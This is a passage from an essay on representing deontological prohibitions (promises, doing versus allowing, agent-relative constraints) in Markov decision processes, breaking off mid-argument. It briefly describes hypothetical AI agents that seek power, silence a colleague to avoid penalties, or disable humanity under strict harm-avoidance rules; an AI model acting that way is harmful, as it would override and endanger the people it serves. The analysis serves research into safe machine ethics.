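# Encoding agent-relative, history-dependent prohibitions in Markov decision processes

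## Prohibitions in ethics and states in decision models

In deontological moral theories, some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the better result. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that takes a series of actions in a world that responds to them. Researchers in artificial intelligence and operations research use it to work out which choices give the best results over time. Writing deontological rules into an MDP is difficult because whether a rule forbids an act can depend on who does it, what happened earlier and why the agent does it. The state in an MDP describes only the present world, so whoever builds the model has to decide where, if anywhere, to record a promise that the agent made last week.

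### Constraints

Philosophers usually explain deontology by contrast with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that brings about the best state of affairs. A stock example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If the choice has no other consequences, consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, but deontologists forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, on the most familiar deontological views, each agent must simply obey a moral norm and need not maximise how often people obey it.

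For this reason, a consequentialist cannot capture such prohibitions by counting rights violations among the bad things in the world and minimising them. The American philosopher Robert Nozick discussed this "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and rejected it, treating rights as side constraints on what anyone may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B. A must not kill B, even though W will then break the constraint three times. In a sentence reproduced in *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of University of Virginia lecture slides, Nozick explains that side constraints forbid violating rights for any goal, even that of reducing the total number of violations, whereas someone who aims only to minimise violations may commit one to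 lower the total.

Samuel Scheffler called such rules agent-centred restrictions and pressed the best-known objection to them. *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* defines one, roughly, as a restriction that an agent must sometimes keep even though breaking it once would leave fewer breaches of that same restriction and make no other moral difference. Scheffler was puzzled by how it can be rational to forbid the act that leaves the fewest breaches if breaches are objectionable. Philippa Foot had answered that talk of a "better state of affairs" loses its sense when the state of affairs includes an unjust act. Scheffler replied that the puzzle can be stated without such talk, by counting violations. He traced its force to what he called maximising rationality, the principle that if a goal is desirable and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, then,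 other things being equal, it is rational to take that option. He thought the conflict between this principle and the restrictions was deep because nearly everybody relies on the principle in ordinary life, not only consequentialists.

### Whose act, after what, and why

These constraints are hard to model because they concern the agent's own acts and can depend on the past and on intention.

A rule is agent-relative if it gives each agent a special concern with their own conduct. Hammerton (2017) illustrates this in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* by comparing pairs of rules. Under "Each agent must not kill innocent people", Alfred has to avoid killings by his own hand and Sita has to avoid killings by hers, so the two have different aims. "Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people" is agent-neutral because it gives both of them the same aim. It would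 require Alfred to kill if that were the only way to prevent more killings by others.

There is also a formal test, which Hammerton takes from David McNaughton and Piers Rawling. Rewrite the rule as "for every x, x must ensure that […]" and look inside the brackets. If an x remains there that no rewording can remove, the rule is agent-relative. For promises the two kinds of rule come out like this:

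- For every x, x must ensure that [x keeps the promises x has made].
- For every x, x must ensure that [for every y, y keeps the promises y has made].

The deontologist's rule is the one about x's own promises. Hammerton thinks the test needs revising, partly because not doing something is different from ensuring that you don't do it. An assassin whose bullet misses has not killed the president, but he did not ensure that he wouldn't. The test also counts "each agent must minimize her own killings" as agent-relative, so classifying a rule as agent-relative does not settle whether an agent may break it once to avoid breaking it more often.

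Consent shows most clearly how prohibitions can depend on the past. Nozick treats natural rights as a baseline that people change through their actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with boxing. Everyone has a right not to be punched on the nose. A boxer waives that right by agreeing to a match, and the opponent is then free to throw a punch that may be physically no different from an assault. Contracts can add duties as well as remove them. Someone who borrowed money last year must hand over a sum she could otherwise have kept.

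In a subtler case from medicine, some deontologists count switching off life support as allowing a death, which good consequences may justify, rather than causing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two conditions for this: the staff who disconnect the equipment are the ones who attached it, and they could justifiably have given it to another patient if they had known then what they know now. Both conditions concern the past, so observing the ward only at the moment of disconnection would not show whether they hold.

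Philosophers disagree more about intention. Some hold that a person must never intend an evil, either as an end or as a means, but that good consequences may justify bringing about an evil that is merely foreseen. This is the core of the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. Others tie the prohibition to what the agent causes, and still others require both, so that the rule forbids killing in execution of an intention to kill. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a siding where it will kill one. He turns it because he hates that one man, knowing that the five will live. He acts wrongly on the views that count intention, but not on the view that counts only causing. A bystander who meant well would pull the same lever, send the trolley down the same track and cause the same death.

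### The Markov decision process

An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount rate γ. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The discount rate is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this version, with a finite set of states and rewards attached to states. Other versions attach rewards to actions or transitions.

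The history up to step t is the full sequence of states and actions so far:

hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ)

The Markov property lets the modeller throw most of it away when predicting:

P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) = T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The Markov property means that once the present state and action are known, earlier events do not help predict what happens next. This is more a requirement on the modeler than a claim about the world, since the modeler must include in the state everything about the past that affects the future. The property requires only this predictive information, so the state can omit a promise that changes no later probability.

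A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In its general form it gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. A stationary policy depends on the current state alone, so that π(s) is a single action or a single set of probabilities however the agent came to be in s. The value of a policy from state s is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it:

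V(s, π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s

The optimal value V∗(s) is the highest value that any policy attains from s. Taking this maximum formalises Scheffler's maximising rationality, with discounted reward as the goal.

An agent that cares only about this sum gains nothing from remembering its history. For any reward function and any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues rely on this standard result when they consider only such policies. It also explains why a course text from McGill University (2026) can assume that decisions and values are "a function only of the current state".

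The transition function T captures physical limits by fixing what each action can bring about, but moral limits have no obvious place in the model. The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) explains Nozick's constraints by imagining a person with no other beings around, who would be limited only by the laws of physics. Moral limits arise once there are other people. A moral constraint therefore concerns acts that the agent is able to do. Among S, A, T, R and γ, only the reward function R can count against an available act, and a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh a low reward.

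### A promised secret

A small example shows where a prohibition gets lost. A friend has told the agent a secret and asks it to keep quiet. In the state "start" the agent either promises secrecy or declines to promise. Either way it moves to the state "talk", a conversation with somebody else, where it discloses the secret or withholds it. Disclosing leads to the state "public" and withholding leads to "private". Every transition is certain:

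- T(talk | start, promise) = T(talk | start, decline) = 1
- T(public | talk, disclose) = 1
- T(private | talk, withhold) = 1

The states "public" and "private" are terminal, meaning that every action in them leads back to the same state. The rule is that the agent must not disclose the secret after promising to keep it. The process can run in four ways.

| Choice at "start" | Choice at "talk" | Final state | Verdict of the rule |
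|---|---|---|---|
| promise | disclose | public | forbidden |
| promise | withhold | private | permitted |
| decline | disclose | public | permitted |
| decline | withhold | private | permitted |

A list that marks each state-action pair "permitted" or "forbidden" cannot express the rule, because it has only one entry for disclosing at "talk". That entry would have to be "forbidden" after the history (start, promise, talk) and "permitted" after (start, decline, talk). The modeller must therefore either forbid an agent that made no promise from disclosing or permit an agent to break its promise.

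Rewards on these states do no better. An agent that promises and then discloses collects

R(start) + γR(talk) + γ²R(public)/(1 − γ)

and an agent that declines and then discloses collects exactly the same sum. A heavy penalty on "public" does discourage disclosure, but with equal force whether or not there was a promise. Nor would it help to charge the agent a fee for promising. It pays the fee at "start" whatever it does afterwards, so the fee cancels out of any later comparison between disclosing and withholding. Yet nothing is wrong with the example as an MDP. The promise has no effect on what follows from disclosing or withholding, so "talk" meets the Markov property in full.

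An agent that leaves nothing to chance can tell from its own policy whether it promised, so the rule can be enforced without changing the states. There are four ways to fix one action at "start" and one at "talk", and it is enough to forbid the one policy that promises and then discloses. But if the agent promises with probability 1/2 and then, seeing only that it is at "talk", discloses with probability q, it breaks a promise with probability q/2. To avoid any violation it must never disclose, even when it made no promise. An agent that remembered its earlier choice could withhold after promising and disclose after declining, which would make the secret public half the time without breaking the rule. Memory did not help the agent pursue reward, but it does increase what the agent can do while keeping this rule. An observer who finds the agent at "talk" also needs to know whether it promised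 in order to judge what it may do next.

The other two features are missing as well. If a colleague overheard the secret and published it, a modeller with only these four states would record the result as "public", although the agent had broken no promise. The model also uses the same action, "disclose", whether the agent speaks to warn someone of a danger or to humiliate the friend.

### What hangs on the encoding

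Part of the interest in such encodings comes from AI safety, and the hope that a machine with sound moral rules would be safe. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that advanced systems governed by standard versions of deontology "need not be especially safe". Many deontologists think the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting. Since every new person will suffer as well as enjoy things, a system that applied this asymmetry strictly might judge procreation impermissible. An agent-relative rule would presumably stop it from killing people to prevent them from having children. But if the rule also required it to minimise its own future wrongs, it might disable humanity now, before anyone could use it to help create vast numbers of new beings. Adding absolute prohibitions on harm would not easily solve the problem. Almost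 every act carries some risk of serious harm, so a ban on all risky acts would leave the system unable to act. A ban only on acts above some probability of harm would rest on an arbitrary threshold and give no guidance between two forbidden options. D'Alessandro does not conclude that moral alignment is pointless, or that no set of moral rules could produce safe behaviour.

The encoding also matters for formal work on whether agents tend to seek power. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Turner and colleagues prove that in MDPs with certain symmetries most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and most later theorems of this kind build on their model. Thorstad doubts that such theorems show agents would pursue power even when doing so would be catastrophic for others. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but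 he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the rule of law. The theorems assume a given set of states and actions, which changes if a prohibition removes "disclose" or a record of promises splits "talk" into two states.

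## Marking an act as the agent's own

A list of forbidden states cannot express the rule against disclosing, because the secret can get out without the agent's help. Suppose that a colleague knows it too, and leaks it with probability p if the agent withholds:

- T(public | talk, withhold) = p
- T(private | talk, withhold) = 1 − p

Disclosing still leads to "public" for certain. The agent now has a third action, "stop", which silences the colleague (for example, by getting him sent home), leads to "private" for certain, and reduces the agent's reward by k. We assume for now that the agent promised, since "talk" doesn't record whether it did.

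A ban on "public" would now rule out withholding as well as disclosing whenever p is above zero. Only "stop" would remain, and an agent that could not stop the colleague would have no permitted action. A penalty on "public" also goes wrong. Let g be what the agent gains by disclosing and c the penalty for ending in "public", both discounted to the moment of choice. Then disclosing is worth g − c, withholding −pc and stopping −k. The agent prefers withholding to disclosing only if c > g/(1 − p), and at that penalty it will stop the colleague whenever k < pc. With g = 1 and p = 0.9, the penalty must exceed 10, so the agent would stop the colleague for any k up to 9. The modeller wanted only to keep the agent itself from disclosing, but the penalty also gives it a reason to silence the colleague. In Hammerton's terms, the penalty expresses the agent-neutral rule.

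### Labelling transitions

The repair is to mark the step and not the place where it ends. Let L(s, a, s′) be the set of act types that the agent performs in going from s to s′ by action a:

- L(talk, disclose, public) = {disclosure}
- L(talk, withhold, public) = ∅

If the modeller attaches a penalty c to the label, disclosing is worth g − c, withholding 0 and stopping −k. Any c above g now deters disclosure, whatever the value of p, and the agent gains nothing by interfering with the colleague. The modeller can instead remove the labelled action.

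The modeler still has to decide what "disclosure" means. Suppose the listener is hard of hearing and hears the agent with probability q. If he doesn't hear, the colleague leaks the secret with probability p, as before. "Disclosure" could mean the physical act of speaking, an act likely to make the secret public, or an act that actually makes it public.

| What happens | Label for the movement | Label for the likely result | Label for the actual result |
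|---|---|---|---|
| Agent speaks, listener hears | yes | yes, if q is high enough | yes |
| Agent speaks, nobody hears, colleague stays silent | yes | yes, if q is high enough | no |
| Agent speaks, nobody hears, colleague leaks | yes | yes, if q is high enough | no |
| Agent withholds, colleague leaks | no | no | no |

If the label names movements, the modeller needs a list of them. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, considers the rule "never kill a human". A list of methods and weapons will never be complete, and an agent that gains by killing will find a method that isn't on it. Rewording the rule to forbid causing a death doesn't remove the difficulty, because the modeller must then define "cause".

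The actual result is hard to label because the triple (talk, disclose, public) covers both the case where the listener heard and the case where he didn't but the colleague leaked. Among the runs in which the agent speaks and the secret gets out, the colleague alone is responsible in a fraction (1 − q)p/(q + (1 − q)p), which is one third when p and q are both one half. To tell these cases apart, the modeller has to split "public" into two states according to how the secret got out.

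A label for likely results needs a threshold, but the threshold can be part of the act type. Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* gives the example of a constraint against taking more than an n chance of murdering someone to save fewer than n × 1,000 lives. Paola can spin a wheel that will certainly save 499 people and has a 0.5 chance of killing a bystander. She must not spin it, because she would have to save at least 500 people to take a risk of that size. The constraint is absolute, although it forbids only a narrowly defined kind of risk-taking.

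Some act types do not refer to any physical effect. Woollard points out in *Most Ways I could Move* that if someone promises not to sit down and then sits, he breaks the promise in sitting down, rather than causing it to be broken. A label for promise-breaking therefore depends on the earlier promise as well as the current step, so assigning it requires memory.

### Before or after the outcome

Jilk formalizes the difference between condemning an act when the agent does it and condemning it only once its result is known. His agent alternates between actions y and percepts x, producing a history y₁x₁y₂x₂…yₙxₙ. A deontology is any set G of good histories. It is consequence-independent if, for every history h, action y and pair of percepts x and x′, the history hyx is in G exactly when hyx′ is, so the last percept never matters. In an MDP, this means L(s, a, s′) is the same for every s′ that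 the action may lead to. Labels for movements and for likely results meet this condition, but labels for actual results do not. Under a consequence-independent rule, Hammerton's assassin has done the forbidden act even though his bullet missed.

An agent can always be sure of keeping a consequence-independent rule if each good history leaves it some good action. Jilk calls this condition viability, but his definition is slightly too weak for other rules. It requires that for every percept there be an action that keeps the history good. But the agent acts before it perceives, so it needs a single action that keeps the history good whatever percept follows, and Jilk assumes this in his proof. For example, a rule might require the agent's weather forecasts to come true. For every kind of weather some forecast complies, but the agent must choose its forecast before it sees the weather, so no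 forecast is sure to comply.

The difference matters for enforcement. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a component that receives the history and the agent's next proposed action and allows the action only if it conforms. For a consequence-independent rule, the governor can decide without predicting what the action will cause. For other rules, it has to predict the consequences, and then either block every action that might break the rule or allow some of them.

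Jilk also asks where the agent ends. A program can apply a rule without predicting any physics only as far out as the signal it sends to its motors. The boundary can also be drawn too far in. He imagines an inner module that can output only "good" or "bad" and always outputs "good". It's easy to prove that this module complies, but the proof is worthless because the rest of the machine determines what happens.

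### Doing and allowing

Under the labels above, the colleague's leak counts as the colleague's act, not the agent's. This relies on a distinction between making a disclosure and allowing one, but nothing in an MDP corresponds to that distinction. At each step the agent takes exactly one action from the set A, and "withhold" is an action like any other.

One way to supply the difference is to choose a default action, written ∅, that stands for doing nothing, and to measure the agent's contribution against it:

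D(s, a) = T(public | s, a) − T(public | s, ∅)

With "withhold" as the default, disclosing scores 1 − p, withholding scores 0 and stopping scores −p. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) similarly starts from the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, which compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been had the agent not acted, and replaces "not acted" with a chosen default action or policy. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also uses a default, and warns that the verdict depends heavily on the modeller's choice.

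Under the simple difference D, the score for disclosing falls to zero as p approaches 1, so an agent whose colleague was sure to leak the secret anyway would count as merely allowing it to get out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts a case of Frances Howard-Snyder's that raises the same problem. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still plainly killed the victim. Both papers on harm address this problem by replacing the bare comparison with a formal analysis of what actually caused what, though they keep the default.

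The default has its own problems. Jonathan Bennett imagines an agent who finds himself sitting on someone's chest. If he stays still, she suffocates, and it seems wrong to say that he only let her die. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same point about machines. If a system driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. They review methods that penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, for which researchers have had to define inaction exactly. The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing only in the latest step, starting from the actual previous state.

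The inaction and stepwise baselines fail in different cases. If an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, the inaction baseline counts the intact vase as a deviation, so the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive, but it also removes good ones. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping and lets in a wind that will knock over a vase, it is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not reduce the penalty. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a test environment for such side effects, adds that the stepwise baseline may favour inaction when safety requires the agent to act.

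The promised secret raises the same choice in a moral case. Suppose that an hour ago the agent left its notes on the colleague's desk. Under a stepwise baseline, the notes are already there, so the agent now merely allows any leak that follows. Under a baseline fixed at the start, the leak counts against the agent until it takes the notes back. The second verdict seems better here, but the same baseline leads the agent to put the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline. Four years later, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still used the stepwise one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports another candidate from a 2021 blog post by Vanessa Kosoy, a policy of always delegating to a human. This would avoid the car crash if the human can drive, but it makes the line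 between doing and allowing depend on how well the human acts.

Bennett's proposal would let a modeller do without a default, but with a finite list of actions, its classifications depend on how the modeller divides them. Roughly, an agent is responsible through action if most of the ways he could have moved would not have led to the result, and through omission if most of them would. At "talk", one action in three is a disclosure, so disclosing is a doing. If the modeller splits it into whispering, phoning, writing and emailing, four actions in six are disclosures, and disclosing becomes an omission. Woollard defends Bennett's idea by constructing a measure of the space of possible bodily movements. The number of ways to push a car then doesn't matter, as long as there are far more ways of moving without pushing it, but an MDP's list of actions has no such measure.

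Philippa Foot looked instead at the sequence of events that ends in harm. On her account, an agent does harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing a barrier or failing to put one up. This classifies Franz and Hans correctly, since Franz started the sequence. It also distinguishes doing harm from moving, since an actor can spoil a performance by staying at home. But transition probabilities do not show who started a sequence, so the modeller would need states detailed enough to follow each one, or would have to label acts as doing or allowing by hand.

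### Systems that forbid or rank states

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) cites a survey in which 22 of 50 implementations of ethical machines used some deontological elements. The paper describes deontology as focused on actions themselves, but several systems called deontological apply their rules to states.

In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) represent a deontological theory as a set of forbidden states, each a true-or-false variable that must not take a certain value. Their program evaluates each action from the end of every possible course of events. A rule violation counts against an action if an alternative could have avoided it and was less likely to lead to one. In their example, a university library system can use other students' borrowing data to recommend a useful book to a student. Recommending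 the book raises the student's chance of passing a test from 0.3 to 0.54, but the system does not recommend it when "data protection violation" is a forbidden state.

This resembles a rule about the library's own conduct only because no other event in the example can make that variable true. The same procedure can handle the promised secret, with "public" as the forbidden state. Disclosing leads to that state with probability 1, withholding with probability p, and stopping the colleague with probability 0. The outcome in which the agent withholds and the colleague leaks therefore counts against withholding, because stopping the colleague would have prevented it. The procedure gives withholding an acceptability of 1 − p and stopping the colleague an acceptability of 1, so the agent must stop the colleague. Kolker and colleagues also assess ignoring the book like any other act, so their procedure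 cannot distinguish doing from allowing.

The deontic agent in *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) ranks states. Before each step, it switches from its planned action if another available action would produce a higher-ranked state. It was tested in a simulated rescue on a 20 × 20 grid with hazard zones that the vehicle ought not to enter, and it never entered one in 1,000 random scenarios. When hazard zones added no travel time, it completed 81.1% of its assigned rescues, while an agent that ignored the rule completed all of them. The deontic agent complied even though this meant fewer rescues, as a deontologist would expect.

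The ranked states describe where the agent's own vehicle is, and only the agent can move it in the simulation, so ranking the states has the same effect as labeling the agent's acts. If a flood could sweep the vehicle into a hazard zone, the count of violations would have to distinguish being carried in from driving in. If the ranking also covered other people's vehicles, the agent would have a reason to block their way.

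*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) takes an even more consequentialist approach. Its constraints are formulas about what an agent ought to do, but the underlying logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, derives the agent's duties from maximising a value function.

### Writing "I did it" into the outcome

A defender of such systems can answer that a state can record whatever the modeller chooses, including who did what. Lindner and colleagues note in passing that one can always extend the state to include the last action. Each state s then becomes a pair (s, ℓ), where ℓ labels the last action. (public, disclosure) and (public, ∅) are now different states, so a reward on states can penalise the first but not the second.

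Moral philosophers call the equivalent move consequentialising, an idea Portmore traces to Amartya Sen's work in 1982. It rewrites a deontological theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, counting the agent's own act as part of that outcome. An outcome in which I break a promise may then rank lower for me than one in which two other people break theirs, while each of them has a different ranking. Values that differ between agents in this way are called agent-relative. Portmore stresses that an end need not be a later effect of an act, since someone whose end is to run achieves it by running.

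He contrasts this with Nozick's side constraints. In an MDP, this is the difference between penalizing a labelled action and removing it. Within a single model, the two can have the same effect. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the label depends only on the state and the action, and every state offers an unlabelled action, then any penalty above (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) keeps an optimal agent from ever doing the labelled act. But if someone later adds a larger reward to the model without raising the penalty, an optimal agent may do the labelled act, which it could not do if the action had been removed.

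James Dreier holds that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts, though Campbell Brown disagrees. With finitely many actions, some action always has the highest value, so a theory that allows real dilemmas, in which whatever the agent does is wrong, has no counterpart that simply tells the agent to maximise value.

The more troubling objection concerns motive. If I refuse to break one promise to prevent five other breaches because it would be bad for *me* to break it, I seem to care more about having clean hands than about the people who will be let down. Some deontologists do talk this way. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, trained language models on answers that another model had revised to fit a written moral code. Their deontological code makes it one's duty to keep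 one's "own moral agency untainted". In a sample answer about ruining a co-worker's reputation, the revising model repeated the phrase almost word for word, adding a concern for purity to an answer that could have been only about the co-worker.

In *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, Schuessler (2020) thinks that the objection to agent-relative value succeeds and that deontologists should stop relying on such value. He draws on Mark Schroeder, who doubts that the notion makes sense. It can't mean what is good *for* the agent, since doing one's duty may bring no benefit. It also can't mean what is good from the agent's point of view, since the prohibition is supposed to bind everyone regardless of outlook. Dreier answers that "agent-relative value" is a theoretical term like "electron", which gets its meaning from its role in the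 theory. Hammerton answers that common-sense morality already contains rules that require each person to maximise something of their own, and is committed to such values whether or not there is a word for them.

Schuessler replies to Dreier that matching verdicts are not enough. His example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which long predicted the same positions for the stars as the heliocentric theory but explained them less well. His own explanation compares moral agents to key account managers in a firm. The money belongs to the firm and is worth the same in every account, but each manager answers for only one account and may not incur a loss there to spare a colleague a larger one. Likewise, a broken promise is equally bad whoever breaks it, but an agent's account includes only the promises that agent breaks. Schuessler holds that agents keep to their own accounts because the system is the best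 one, not because they want a clean record for themselves.

Much then depends on the claim that the system is best. Schuessler says that it best protects human freedom and dignity, and that no breach of its rules could make the world morally better. A consequentialist will reject the second claim, because in the disputed cases one breach prevents several others. Portmore keeps agent-relative ends but combines them with a Kantian theory of value, which would locate the reason for restraint in the person the agent would otherwise wrong.

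An MDP cannot decide between these explanations. Write ℓᵢ for the label on agent i's last step. Agent i's reward for keeping the rule is then

Rᵢ(s, ℓᵢ) = −c if ℓᵢ contains "disclosure", and 0 otherwise

This function is the same whether c measures a value relative to agent i or a neutral loss counted only against i. The optimal policies are therefore also the same, including anything the agent would do to keep the label off its own record.

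## Forbidding each violation or minimising one's own violations

A penalty on an agent's own breaches can give it a reason to commit one. If breaking a promise today is its only way to avoid breaking five others later, it commits fewer breaches overall by breaking the one. Many deontologists hold that agent-relativity explains why an agent may not kill one person to prevent others from killing five, but Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that this doesn't settle whether an agent may kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. Johnson rejects the view that the agent may do so, and defends constraints that are time-relative as well as agent-relative, so that they concern what the agent does now rather than her total violations over time.

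The promised secret raises the same problem if the agent has made other promises. Suppose the secret is that the friend's workshop will soon close, and the agent has promised five customers one delivery each from that workshop, on days 3 to 7. Another workshop would take over the orders, but only if the agent explains at "talk", on day 0, why it is asking. Disclosing the secret breaks the promise to the friend. If the agent withholds it, it can't make any of the five deliveries, so it breaks a promise on each of those days whatever it does later. Assume the six promises matter equally.

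The agent must be unable to avoid the five later breaches. Steuwer (2020) notes in *One-by-One* that nobody can claim they must do harm now to prevent themselves from doing harm later if they will still be free not to do it. The same holds in an MDP, because an optimal policy settles the later actions along with the present one. Hammerton (2016), in *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, imagines Alfred, who feels homicidal desires taking over his mind and correctly judges that he will kill several people unless he kills one now. An MDP of Alfred's case has to treat his future conduct as part of the environment, with states in which every action kills.

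### Four rules against promise-breaking

In his thesis, Hammerton shows that a ban on promise-breaking can take four forms that ordinary cases don't distinguish. In one such case, Sylvia has promised to meet a friend at two o'clock and has hailed the last taxi, which two strangers could otherwise use to keep comparable promises of their own. Under all four rules, Sylvia should take the taxi, which matches common sense. The verdicts differ when her own promises conflict. In a second case, she has promised Asha, Beth and César a task each, and she can do Asha's and Beth's but not César's as well.

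| Rule | All three tasks due now | César's due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban: never break a promise | every option is wrong | every option is wrong |
| Ban within ability: never break a promise when able not to | no verdict | no verdict |
| Total rule: minimise one's own promise-breaking | break César's | break César's |
| Moment rule: at each moment, minimise one's promise-breaking at that moment | break César's | keep César's |

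Hammerton thinks a deontologist cannot be comfortable with any of these rules. The total rule and the moment rule require Sylvia to minimise something, and he finds it implausible that morality would require this unless the thing were bad. A deontologist who accepts either rule therefore becomes an agent-relative consequentialist. Hammerton embraces that result in the title of his published version, *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules* (2020). The flat ban and the ban within ability avoid this result, but they give Sylvia no advice, not even to keep some promises rather than break all three.

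A deontologist could add a rule for conflicts. If the added rule is the total rule and takes priority over the flat ban, the ban is redundant, because the total rule alone gives the same verdicts. Hammerton knows of only two other plausible additions, and neither always favours the larger group. Sylvia could toss a coin, which gives every promisee an equal chance. Or she could hold a weighted lottery in which César wins with probability 1/3 and Asha and Beth win together with probability 2/3. Most people think she should just keep two promises instead of one. An MDP also could not reward the randomising itself, because the expected return from randomising between two actions is a weighted average of their separate returns, so it never beats the better one.

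The weakest part of this trilemma is the claim that minimising presupposes badness relative to the agent. A firm can require each manager to minimise the losses in their own account, even though a loss is equally bad in any account. If each agent is likewise responsible for its own violations, it could be required to minimise them even though anyone's violations are equally bad. The total rule would then not need agent-relative value, but it would still permit Sylvia to wrong César to avoid later violations of her own.

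The moment rule has a more practical defect. Suppose Sylvia can ensure she keeps a promise due next week by doing an easy chore today. She plainly ought to do it, but the moment rule doesn't require it because no promise is at stake today. To fix this, Hammerton adds the total rule and gives the moment rule priority whenever the two conflict. An agent following both rules would do the chore, and would also keep its friend's secret even if that meant missing the five deliveries.

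### Why the present act might be special

The moment rule makes the date of a breach matter, which needs explaining. According to Steuwer, Johnson relies on an "appeal to full relativity", the claim that whatever supports making constraints relative to the agent also supports making them relative to the time. Steuwer objects that different people lead separate lives, whereas a person is equally responsible for every part of her own life. Suppose you have poisoned five people and can make an antidote only from the organs of a sixth. Steuwer doubts that it matters whether you poisoned them a year ago or a moment ago.

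Hammerton gives a better argument for time-relativity. The deontologist already denies that an agent may break a promise to increase promise-keeping in general. Allowing the agent to break one to increase their own promise-keeping would be too partial to the agent. In either case, the agent uses the person to whom they broke the promise as a means of getting promises to others kept.

Steuwer reaches a similar verdict without relying on time. In his test case, taken from Frances Kamm, an agent plants a bomb that will kill five people and then repents. She can stop it only by shooting a sixth person and placing the body over the bomb. Steuwer argues that her choice is between killing one person and allowing five deaths, because planting the bomb is over, even though she will have killed five if she does nothing. He compares her with someone who has stabbed a victim and sits beside him wondering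 whether to give first aid. If the attacker does nothing, she is now letting him die, exactly as a stranger sitting there with the same thoughts would be.

She owes her own victims something extra and may rescue them before strangers. But Steuwer holds that such special obligations cannot override the claims of third parties, just as someone who manages a waiting list for kidneys may not move her partner up it. The sixth person has a claim not to be killed, while each of the five has at most a claim to be saved. Paintings have no such claims, so he thinks she could use a Monet to shield five equally great Magrittes from her own bomb. He thinks someone who asks "What should it be the case that I will have done?" instead of "What should I do?" is keeping a scorecard of her moral record. *Constraints, you, and your victims* (Steuwer, 2023) again presents this focus on the relation between agent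 and victim as an answer to the charge of excessive self-concern.

In a model with act labels, whether an agent that minimises its violations from now on would shoot depends on when the modeller records the five killings. If the modeller labels the step at which she planted the bomb, waiting adds no label and shooting adds one, so even this agent would wait. If the modeller labels each death as it happens, the same agent would shoot.

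Assigning the violations different dates doesn't help with the deliveries. The agent breaks a promise on day 3 by failing to deliver on day 3, so the customer has the same kind of complaint as the friend would have had. To defend keeping the secret, Steuwer would have to rely on his more general claim that morality assesses acts one at a time.

### An argument from consistency

Nicolas Côté argues the opposite in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021). He holds that if someone can avoid violating many rights later only by violating fewer now, they must do so, provided that the later rights are at least as stringent. He derives this duty from widely accepted consistency constraints on choice.

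A small decision tree shows how consistency could lead there. Add an earlier step at which the agent can book a van. The van would let it fetch replacement goods for three of the five customers without telling anyone the secret, but the agent would then miss the conversation at "talk". Booking the van breaks no promise, and neither does going to the talk. The agent has three complete plans:

- Book the van, and later break two promises.
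- Go to the talk and disclose, breaking one promise.
- Go to the talk and withhold, and later break five promises.

The argument needs three premises:

- *Plan choice.* If neither option at the outset breaks a promise, the agent ought to adopt the plan on which it breaks the fewest.
- *Dynamic consistency.* An agent may adopt a plan if and only if it may take each of the plan's steps when the time comes.
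- *Separability.* What the agent may do at "talk" depends on what lies ahead, and not on options it has already turned down.

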